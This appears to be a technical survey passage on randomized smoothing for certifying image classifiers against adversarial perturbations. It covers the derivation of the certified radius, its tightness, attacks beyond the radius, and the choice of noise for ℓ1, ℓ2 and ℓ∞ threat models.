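# Randomized smoothing: how far its certificates are independent of the model's architecture

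## What randomized smoothing certifies and what is claimed for it

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change the label a classifier gives it. The user takes an existing classifier, most often a neural network that labels images, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and chooses the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a distance around the original image within which the winning label cannot change. The theorem does not depend on the classifier's inner workings, so researchers often describe the method as working for any model.

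### Adversarial examples and their size

Randomized smoothing addresses a weakness in trained classifiers: someone can make them mislabel an input by altering it very slightly. Battista Biggio and colleagues, and independently Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed this in 2013 and 2014. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history. Szegedy's group called such an altered input an adversarial example. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the usual illustration, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it a gibbon. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to search for the pattern, usually by following the network's gradients.

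A proof about "small" changes requires a measure of size. A digital image is a list of numbers, and a perturbation is a list of amounts to add to them. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts, which is ordinary distance. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single amount. The perturbation set is the set of changes that an attacker is assumed able to make, usually all those below a given size in some norm. Researchers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 before measuring. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on the rescaled values, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8, measured on the original scale. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or 8 on the original scale, lets the attacker change every value by 8 at once. A colour image of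 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so changing them all by 8 produces an ℓ2 norm of about 12. A guarantee for ℓ2 changes up to 1.0 therefore doesn't cover most of the changes that the ℓ∞ limit allows.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most defences against adversarial examples are empirical. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The search is approximate, so it can miss the worst perturbation. If it finds no adversarial examples, this shows only that "a specific attack was unable to find any", as Cohen and colleagues put it. Stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences, including defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first.

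A certificate is a proof about one input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines it as a yes-or-no function, where yes means that every point in the perturbation set gets the same label as the input. The certificate is sound if, apart from a stated failure probability, it never returns yes when a perturbation in the set can change the label. A no means either that an adversarial example exists or that the method was too crude to rule one out. Complete methods always determine whether an adversarial example exists. For networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero), complete verification is NP-complete, so nobody expects it to be fast in general.

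Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may resist every attack and still offer no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier's distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny. Researchers therefore score certified classifiers by their certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This share is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, known or unknown.

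### Certificates that depend on the architecture

The main alternatives to smoothing analyse the network itself. Interval bound propagation is the simplest. Suppose two pixels have the value 0.5 and the attacker can move each by 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron that computes twice the first pixel minus the second then produces a value between 0.2 and 0.8, and this range becomes an input to the next layer. The attacker cannot change the label if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the winning class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges tend to widen with depth, because each step treats its inputs as if they varied independently. Tighter methods track linear relations between neurons or split the problem into cases, but they need more computation.

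Every type of layer needs its own rule for passing bounds along. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all such methods either assumed particular architectures or needed extensive customization for new ones. The first half of that statement is now out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a winning tool, α,β-CROWN, whose underlying library handles recurrent networks, Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and general computation graphs. Bright, which came seventh, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. So these methods now depend on architecture largely because someone must add support for each new kind of layer, and some teams have done a lot of this work. Scale is a separate matter. The competition's vision-transformer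 classifiers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, although one of its convolutional networks has 138 million.

Lipschitz networks build the guarantee into the model. A Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network, so a network made of layers with constant 1 has a constant of at most 1. For the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by L√2. For example, a gap of 0.5 and a constant of 1 give a radius of about 0.35. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network and no sampling. For an ordinary network, the same formula gives a radius close to zero, because the product of the layers' constants is usually very large.

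The designer must therefore choose layers whose constants stay small, which rules some out. Attention, the central operation in a Transformer, multiplies the input by a function of itself, so its rate of change has no upper limit. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) leaves out attention for this reason and uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, together with operations that shift features across the image. Its largest model has two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this model reaches 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1. These results are strong for the approach, but they don't help someone who wants a certificate for an already trained Transformer.

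### What smoothing does instead

Smoothing puts no constraint on the layers. The base classifier, f, is the model being wrapped, and it returns one label for one input. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest.

Here z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, drawn separately for each input coordinate. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns its most frequent label on copies of the input with this noise added. If f labels 90% of all noisy copies of a panda image "panda", p_A is 0.9. The certified radius, R, is the distance around the input within which g's label provably does not change, and it grows with both p_A and σ.

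The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points centred on it. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance that is small compared with σ, the cloud shifts too but still covers nearly the same region. This is why a class that f assigns to 90% of the original cloud must keep its majority in the shifted one, wherever f's decision boundaries lie.

The certificate applies only to g, so anyone who wants its protection has to deploy the vote, and f on its own remains as fragile as before. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates it from samples, accepts a small failure probability, and lets the procedure abstain (return no label or no radius) when the samples are inconclusive. Zargarbashi and colleagues say this typically takes around 2,000 runs of the model per input, compared with one for a Lipschitz network.

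Sampling needs only query access to f, which means submitting inputs and reading the labels. Parameter access means reading the weights and computing gradients through them. Many papers call these black-box and white-box access, which can be confusing because the literature on attacks uses the same terms for what the attacker knows. In smoothing, they describe the access of whoever computes the certificate. The attacker may know everything about the model, and Zargarbashi and colleagues assume an attacker who does and who lacks only the random noise drawn at test time.

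### From PixelDP to the 2019 theorem

Voting over noisy copies began as a heuristic. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, trace it to two defences from 2017 and 2018 that came without guarantees. The first proof came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, who called their system PixelDP. Differential privacy is a technique for answering questions about a database with enough randomness that changing one record barely affects the distribution of answers. Lecuyer's group treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Formally, a randomized computation A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any inputs x and x′ at most one unit apart and any set S of possible outputs,

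P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

In the simple case where δ = 0, moving from x to x′ can shrink the winning class's average score by a factor of at most e^ε and raise a rival's by at most the same factor. The label therefore cannot change if the winner's average is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. With ε = 0.3 that factor is about 1.8, so averages of 0.6 and 0.3 pass the test, but 0.5 and 0.3 fail it.

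Lecuyer and colleagues presented PixelDP as a defence that "applies broadly to arbitrary model types". How far this was true depended on where they added the noise. Adding it to the pixels required nothing of the network, but adding it after an inner layer required a bound on how strongly the earlier layers could amplify a change, special training to maintain that bound, and an architecture in which no connection skipped past the noise. For ImageNet, they added noise inside a small separate network trained to reproduce its input, put that network in front of the ready-made classifier Inception-v3, and then trained the classifier for another 20,000 steps. They reported that leaving the noise out of training, which the theory permits, gave near-zero certified accuracy.

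Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, added the noise to the pixels and replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This gave larger certified radii for the same votes. They noted that their procedure "has no constraint on the classifier f", and used that freedom to train f to give similar outputs on clean and noisy images.

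Cohen and colleagues gave the method its present name and proved the exact ℓ2 guarantee for Gaussian noise. The guarantee is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from f's vote probabilities alone. On ImageNet they reached roughly 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Seven years later, LipNeXt reached only 22.4% at radius 1.0, though its certificates have no sampling error and require far less computation.

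### Four claims in one

Cohen and colleagues listed as one of the method's advantages that it "makes no assumptions about the base classifier's architecture", and noted that their main theorem "assumes nothing about f". Later papers have continued to use similar wording. Yang and colleagues described a defence "whose architecture-independence makes it scalable". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that smoothing suits "almost any model architecture or training routine" and requires changes only before the input layer and after the output layer. In November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues wrote that it "wraps around any black-box classifier" and "can be applied to any model", including models that users can reach only through a company's API.

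"Can be applied to" is a loose phrase. A reader could take any of four claims from it:

- The proof assumes nothing about the structure of f.
- Queries to f are enough to compute the certificate.
- Any classifier gets a useful certificate this way.
- The certificate makes the deployed system secure.

None of these follows from the one before it. A theorem about p_A does not establish how many queries it takes to estimate p_A well, or whether the model's owner will allow that many. A procedure that runs on every classifier can still return a radius of zero, or abstain, on most inputs. The opening sentence of the 2019 abstract claims to produce a robust classifier from any classifier "that classifies well under Gaussian noise". This condition restricts f's behaviour but not its architecture, and shorter versions of the claim tend to omit it.

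Security also depends on what attackers do and what else can go wrong in a working system. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the guarantee allows smoothed models to be used in "safety-critical systems with confidence in their reliability". Cullen and colleagues accept that smoothing can be applied to almost any architecture, but argue that certificates of this kind do not yet amount to security.

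## Deriving the certified radius

The certificate's proof is short enough to follow line by line. Reading it that way is the best way to judge the claim that it assumes nothing about the structure of f, because any fact about f that the proof relies on must appear in it.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns one input x. Let c_A be the label that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, the next most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues proved that g still returns c_A at x + δ for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 norm, written ‖δ‖, is less than

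R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into the matching t. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and probabilities below one half give negative values. The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because sampling provides only bounds on these probabilities.

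With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. The Gaussian is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shrinks to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

At a noise level of 0.5 this gives the following radii:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

When p_A is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the radius. Raising p_A from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.51 to R, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percentage point, adds 0.38. R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so f can return c_A with probability 1 only if it returns c_A almost everywhere.

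With more than two classes, the general formula can give a larger radius than the two-class formula, which treats all labels other than c_A as one. If f returns c_A on 60% of the noisy copies and splits the rest evenly between two other labels, then at σ = 0.5 the general formula gives a radius of 0.27 and the two-class formula gives 0.13. If p_A is only 0.4 and no other label has a probability above 0.2, the general formula still gives 0.15, while the two-class formula certifies no radius. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless used the two-class formula in their experiments. They had observed that most of the probability outside c_A usually goes to one other label, so combining the other labels reduces the radius only slightly.

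### The worst base classifier

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, with p_A above one half. An attacker then adds a fixed perturbation δ to x. The smoothed classifier keeps its label if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The user doesn't know in advance which δ the attacker will choose, and so can use only the share measured at x. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider all the functions that return A with probability p_A around x, and find the one that returns A least often around x + δ.

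The derivation treats a classifier as a region S, the set of points it labels A. S can have any shape, as long as the noise distribution centred on x gives it a probability of exactly p_A. (If the true probability is higher, that only helps.) The worst classifier is the one whose region has the lowest probability when the noise is centred on x + δ instead.

Some points are more useful to the attacker than others, and the densities of the two clouds determine which. At a point u, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is

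exp( δ·(u − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The dot product δ·(u − x) is ‖δ‖ times the distance from x to u measured along the direction of δ. The ratio depends on u only through this distance, so it rises steadily in the direction of the attack and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it.

The ratio at a point is the amount of the shifted cloud that the region S takes in there per unit of the original cloud. S has to contain p_A of the original cloud, and the attacker wants it to contain as little of the shifted cloud as possible, so the attacker's best choice is to take every point whose ratio is below some threshold t. Because the ratio depends only on position along δ, these points form a half-space H, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

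Any other region S that contains p_A of the original cloud contains at least as much of the shifted cloud as H does. Turning H into S means removing some points from H and adding some from outside it. The removed and added points have the same probability m under the original cloud, because H and S both contain p_A of it. The removed points have ratios of at most t, so removing them takes away at most t·m of the shifted cloud. The added points have ratios of at least t, so they bring in at least t·m.

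This argument is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from statistical testing. For a sample drawn from one of two distributions, the lemma gives the test that detects the second distribution most often at a fixed rate of false alarms. Here, the worst base classifier is the best possible detector of the attacker's shift. It returns B on only 1 − p_A of the original cloud, and on as much of the shifted cloud as that limit allows.

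All that remains is to find where the boundary lies. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For H to contain a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ towards that boundary, so H contains a share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the shifted cloud. This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the two-class radius.

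For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary lies 0.64 from x. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, f must still return A on at least 75% of the noisy copies. A move of 0.64 can reduce that share to 50%, and a move of 1.0 can reduce it to 24%.

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the direction of the attack, so a perturbation of 0.64 shifts the image by more than one standard deviation. The noise as a whole is much larger, with a typical ℓ2 norm of about 194 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but almost all of it lies in directions in which the two clouds do not differ.

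The proof for more than two classes uses two half-spaces, one on the near side for the winner and one on the far side for a rival. The winner's share at x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the rival's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The winner therefore stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The factor of one half appears because the same perturbation can lower the winner's share and raise the rival's.

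### What the proof needs to know

The proof does not depend on layers, weights, gradients or continuity. The base classifier f could be a neural network, a decision tree or a program that picks some of its labels at random, since the theorem also covers random functions. Any processing after the noise is added counts as part of f. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, added noise to the image before rescaling the colour channels, so their radii refer to the original image.

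The proof's assumptions all concern the noise and the setting. The noise must be Gaussian, with the same σ in every coordinate and at every input. If σ changed from x to x + δ, the two noise distributions would have different widths, the density ratio would take a different form, and the formula for R would no longer follow. The same f must also classify the noisy samples around both points. The proof puts no condition on the model's architecture, so the first of the four claims holds in full.

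Because the certificate assumes nothing about f's architecture, R has to be small enough to hold for the worst f that fits the votes. Knowing that f is a residual network or a Transformer rarely allows a larger R, because the worst case is a linear classifier, and a large enough network of any common type can imitate one closely.

A larger radius requires a fact about f that rules out the half-space. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) gives a simple example where f returns a score between 0 and 1 and has a known Lipschitz constant. Such a score cannot jump from 1 to 0 at a boundary the way the half-space does, so a tighter bound holds. Methods that use such knowledge need more than votes and are covered later.

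### Why votes alone cannot give a larger radius

Cohen and colleagues prove in their second theorem that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the required probabilities at x but makes g return a different label at x + δ. In the two-class case, this classifier is the half-space H already constructed in the proof. A user who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule out such a classifier, and so cannot certify g's label for any perturbation longer than R. The theorem requires p_A and p_B, or the bounds used in their place, to add up to at most 1, which is a mild condition because the true probabilities always satisfy it.

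The earlier guarantees were well below this limit. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the differential-privacy bound of Lecuyer and colleagues, as Cohen and colleagues restate it, gives a radius of about 0.20, compared with 0.64 for the tight formula. The bound of Li and colleagues lies between the two. All three use the same base classifier, noise and votes, so the improvement comes entirely from the proof.

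The distance at which g actually changes its label can be larger than R, even though the theorem is tight. In the second theorem, δ is fixed first and a bad f is then chosen for that δ. A user has one particular f, which may be far from the worst case. It also can't be the worst case in every direction at once, because each direction has its own worst-case half-space.

Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme example with a single input coordinate and σ = 1. In one version, f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noise lands outside that interval about 54% of the time, so the smoothed classifier g returns A, with a certified radius of only about 0.1. But moving x in either direction shifts the noise away from the interval and makes A more frequent, so g returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its label. Widening the interval slightly brings p_A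 closer to one half and R closer to zero, and g still returns A everywhere. A small R can therefore mean that g is fragile at x, or only that the class probabilities at x don't show how robust it is.

### The linear case

For a two-class linear classifier, the formula gives the exact radius. Such a classifier returns one label where w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative, so its boundary is flat. A Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half of its probability on that side, so the smoothed classifier g agrees with the base classifier f everywhere.

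The distance from x to the boundary is d = |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The noise changes f's label only when it pushes the point more than d towards the boundary, so p_A = Φ(d/σ). Substituting this into the two-class formula gives

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d.

The certified radius is the true distance to the boundary, and a perturbation just beyond it does change the label.

For this classifier, R does not depend on the noise level σ. For an input 0.8 from the boundary, p_A is 0.945 at σ = 0.5 and 0.788 at σ = 1, but R is 0.8 both times. The formula for R includes σ as a factor, but raising σ also lowers p_A, and here the two effects cancel completely. Whether more noise increases the radius for another classifier depends on how quickly its p_A falls.

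### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Trained networks lie somewhere between the linear case, where R is exact, and the interval example, where it is far too small. To see where, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that g labelled correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for a perturbation larger than R that changed the label. Their attack followed the network's gradients for 20 steps, using 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. It succeeded on 17% of the images with perturbations of up to 1.5R, and on 53% with perturbations of up to 2R.

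For about half of the images, then, R was at least half of the true distance to a label change. The failures are much weaker evidence about that distance, since the attack may have missed a perturbation that exists. The experiment also didn't test distances just past R, so it cannot show how often the certificate is close to exact.

This attack may have missed some successful perturbations because at each step it tried to increase the average loss over the noisy copies, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. One copy with a tiny probability can dominate that average, although it counts for only one vote. Suppose one perturbation gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on two noisy copies, and another gives 0.4 on both. The average losses are 3.5 and 0.92, so the attack would select the first perturbation. Yet the average probability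 of the correct label is 0.45 under the first and 0.40 under the second, so the second is closer to overturning the result. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their objective was not the one an attacker cares about.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, corrected this by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. They tested their attack on Cohen and colleagues' models for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With a single noisy copy per step, it did worse than an ordinary attack on f. It became stronger as they added copies, up to about 128, and narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy under attack and their certified accuracy.

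The figures of 17% and 53% are therefore probably too low, and the certificates are probably closer to the true distances than these figures imply, though Salman and colleagues' evidence comes from a different dataset. Part of the gap is also unrelated to the theorem, because the experiments compute R from a cautious estimate of p_A, which gives a smaller radius than the exact p_A would.

### The same result as a Lipschitz bound

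Soon after the 2019 theorem appeared, Levine, Singla and Feizi (*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, 2019) and Salman and colleagues published a more general form of it. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be the average of h over noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so a perturbation δ can change it by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

To recover the certified radius, let h be 1 wherever f returns c_A and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ(x) is p_A. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. By the same argument, it can raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so the two values cannot meet until ‖δ‖ reaches R.

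The transformation by Φ⁻¹ matters because a vote near 100% can change only slowly. At σ = 0.5, the maximum rate of change per unit of distance is 0.80 for a vote of 50% but only about 0.05 for a vote of 99%. Applying the 0.80 limit to every vote would give a radius of 0.50 at p_A = 0.9, and never more than about 0.63, however lopsided the vote. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 just enough to make the limit 1/σ everywhere. Salman and colleagues therefore describe the result as a nonlinear Lipschitz property.

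A Lipschitz network's constant depends on its layers, so attention is a problem for this approach. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer that it has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In randomized smoothing, the Lipschitz constant comes from the noise and is 1/σ whether or not the base classifier f contains attention.

The general form also applies to outputs other than labels. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies it to feature encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for other models to use. The score measures how similar the features of noisy copies are to those of the clean input, and the method gives a lower limit on that similarity when an attacker changes the input.

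Another extension deals with a weakness of the ordinary radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside R can still push the vote down to just above one half. The label of g is then unchanged, but a procedure that estimates the vote from a limited number of samples will often abstain. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) gives the distance within which the vote stays above any chosen threshold p₀:

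R(p₀) = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the label cannot change within a distance of 1.16, and the vote for it stays above 60% within 1.04.

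## Matching the noise to the attack and to the kind of input

The 2019 theorem holds for any base classifier f, but it assumes Gaussian noise, an attack bounded in ℓ2 norm, and a numerical input to which noise can be added. Changing any of these assumptions requires a new formula for the radius, and sometimes no useful formula exists.

With Gaussian noise, the largest perturbation that the votes can certify has ℓ2 length R in every direction. The certified perturbations therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball, and the region guaranteed in any other norm has to fit inside it.

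The Neyman–Pearson argument also works for other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states it for arbitrary inputs and noise distributions, and applies it to an attacker who changes training labels instead of pixels. But the worst f is usually no longer a half-space, so each kind of noise needs its own calculation.

### Noise for ℓ1 attacks

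The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the sizes of its changes. Uniform noise, which moves each pixel by a random amount between −λ and λ, suits this norm, and the proof is even shorter than the Gaussian one. The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If the attacker changes one pixel by r, the cube slides sideways and leaves a share r/(2λ) of its old volume uncovered. If the attacker changes several pixels, the uncovered share is at most the sum of the separate shares, which is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation divided by 2λ. The vote for the top class cannot fall by more than this share, because f sees the same points as before in the rest of the cube. The label is therefore safe as long as the ℓ1 norm is below

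R₁ = 2λ · (p_A − 1/2).

Yang and colleagues give a formula that covers this case and many others. It applies to noise that is independent in each coordinate, symmetric, and of a suitably regular shape. The largest ℓ1 radius that the votes can support is then the value that the noise in one coordinate stays below with probability p_A. For Gaussian noise this is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so a Gaussian certificate has the same radius in ℓ1 as in ℓ2. Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, also fits the formula. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the three kinds of noise give these ℓ1 radii:

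| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.86 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, and Laplace noise does when it is nearly unanimous. The uniform radius cannot exceed λ, which is 0.87 here.

Uniform noise did clearly better than Laplace noise in experiments. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' classifiers reached 49% certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 1 and 25% at radius 4 with uniform noise, compared with 40% and 14% with Laplace noise. Capping the certified radius at λ did little harm because they chose the best noise scale separately for each radius. A certificate at radius 4 requires λ above 4, so the noise must be several times larger than the whole range of pixel values.

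Yang and colleagues also explain why the cube works. They prove that, when the vote is close to one half, it changes most slowly under ℓ1 attacks if the surfaces of constant noise density are cubes, and under ℓ2 attacks if they are spheres. This doesn't prove that uniform noise is best for every input. For ℓ2 attacks they tried several other kinds of noise with spherical surfaces, and none did better than the Gaussian.

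### Small changes to every pixel

The mismatch is most serious for ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every input value slightly. If an attacker changes all d values by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to R/√d. Salman and colleagues certified ℓ∞ robustness this way.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 then covers an ℓ∞ change of 0.0013, or about a third of one grey level out of 255. If the image file holds whole grey levels, an attacker cannot make a change that small, so the ℓ∞ certificate rules out nothing. (The ℓ2 certificate is still worth having. It covers a change of one grey level to any 16,000 or so of the values, about a tenth of them.)

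Covering the common ℓ∞ limit of 8 grey levels requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with p_A at 0.999, Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 3.9 to reach that radius, which is nearly four times the range of pixel values.

Results are better for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3 grey levels in every value. The 43% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reached at that radius therefore also holds against an attacker who can change every value by two levels.

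Uniform noise does far worse here. When every coordinate shifts by ε, the noise cubes around the original and altered images share only (1 − ε/(2λ))^d of their volume. With λ = 1, a change of 8 grey levels and a 224 by 224 image, this share is below 10^−1,000. The votes around x then carry almost no information about the votes around the altered image.

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) tested a family of noise distributions that can be tuned to the ℓp norm. This norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, and it approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. The noise has a density proportional to e^(−|z/σ|^p) in each coordinate, which is Laplace at p = 1, Gaussian at p = 2 and close to uniform when p is very large. It gave usable certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for p = 3, 4 and 5, but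 the certified radius goes to zero as p grows.

Hayes's argument establishes only a weakness of one bound, although Hayes presents it as a negative result about randomized smoothing. To certify robustness for a large p, the bound must also cover every smaller p, and another proof might avoid that requirement. Using a moderate p in place of ℓ∞ doesn't help, because for an ImageNet image the ℓp ball reaches 99% of the volume of the ℓ∞ ball only when p is about 1.35 million.

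### Limits on any noise distribution

Two results from 2020 do cover all noise distributions. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, suppose that some noise protects every possible base classifier against ℓp changes of size ε, wherever the top class leads the runner-up by more than γ. For p of 2 or more, they prove that the average squared noise per coordinate must be at least

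(ε²/800) · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − γ)/γ².

For p = 2 the power of d is zero, so the required noise does not depend on the size of the image. For ℓ∞ the power is one, so the noise's standard deviation must grow in proportion to √d.

The proof is easiest to follow with an example that uses a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ∞ limit of 8 grey levels, and a vote split of 90% to 10%, which makes γ 0.8.

The first step compares the noise with a copy of itself shifted by an allowed perturbation. The probabilities that the two assign to any set of points differ by at most 0.8. If they differed by more for some set, someone could use that set to build a base classifier (partly random, if necessary) whose top class led by more than 0.8 at the original input but lost at the perturbed one.

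If the attacker adds or subtracts 8 grey levels at every pixel value, the perturbation has length 12.2. The same argument applies to any interval of that length along the perturbation's direction. Shifting the noise by the perturbation moves everything in the interval past its far end, so the probability beyond that end rises by exactly the probability the interval held. That rise is at most 0.8, so no interval of this length holds more than 80% of the noise, and at least 20% of the noise lies 6.1 or more from the centre. The average squared noise in this direction is therefore at least 0.2 × 6.1², or about 7.4.

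Blum and colleagues show that at least d/2 such directions exist, all perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths add up to at least 7.4 × d/2. Averaging over the d coordinates and taking the square root gives a typical noise size of at least 1.9 per pixel value, nearly twice the distance from black to white.

The general formula gives only 0.24 for the same case, because its constant has to work for every γ, and researchers routinely use more noise than that. The published bound proves how the noise must grow with d, but it doesn't by itself show that ImageNet images are too large. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying in ℓ2 and dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

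Yang and colleagues object that this evidence is indirect, since a need for large noise doesn't prove that classification must fail. Their own theorem adds an accuracy condition, which requires that for any two inputs at least one unit apart, some base classifier's votes differ noticeably between them. Under this condition, and for votes fairly close to one half, the certified ℓp radius is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ this factor is 1/√d. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 the limit is a constant, so the radius cannot grow with the size of the image. The result holds even if the noise distribution varies from input to input, and Gaussian noise already achieves the best possible dependence on d.

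The accuracy condition, which they call very mild, is stronger than that for images. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are one unit apart in ℓ∞. The condition requires the noise to leave them distinguishable, although classifying animals or vehicles doesn't require telling them apart. Noise that hides single pixels but preserves larger shapes violates the condition without ruining the classifier, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

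### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues had already made a similar argument. They show a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize in the larger image but hard in the smaller one. They conclude that larger images allow a larger σ, and so a larger radius.

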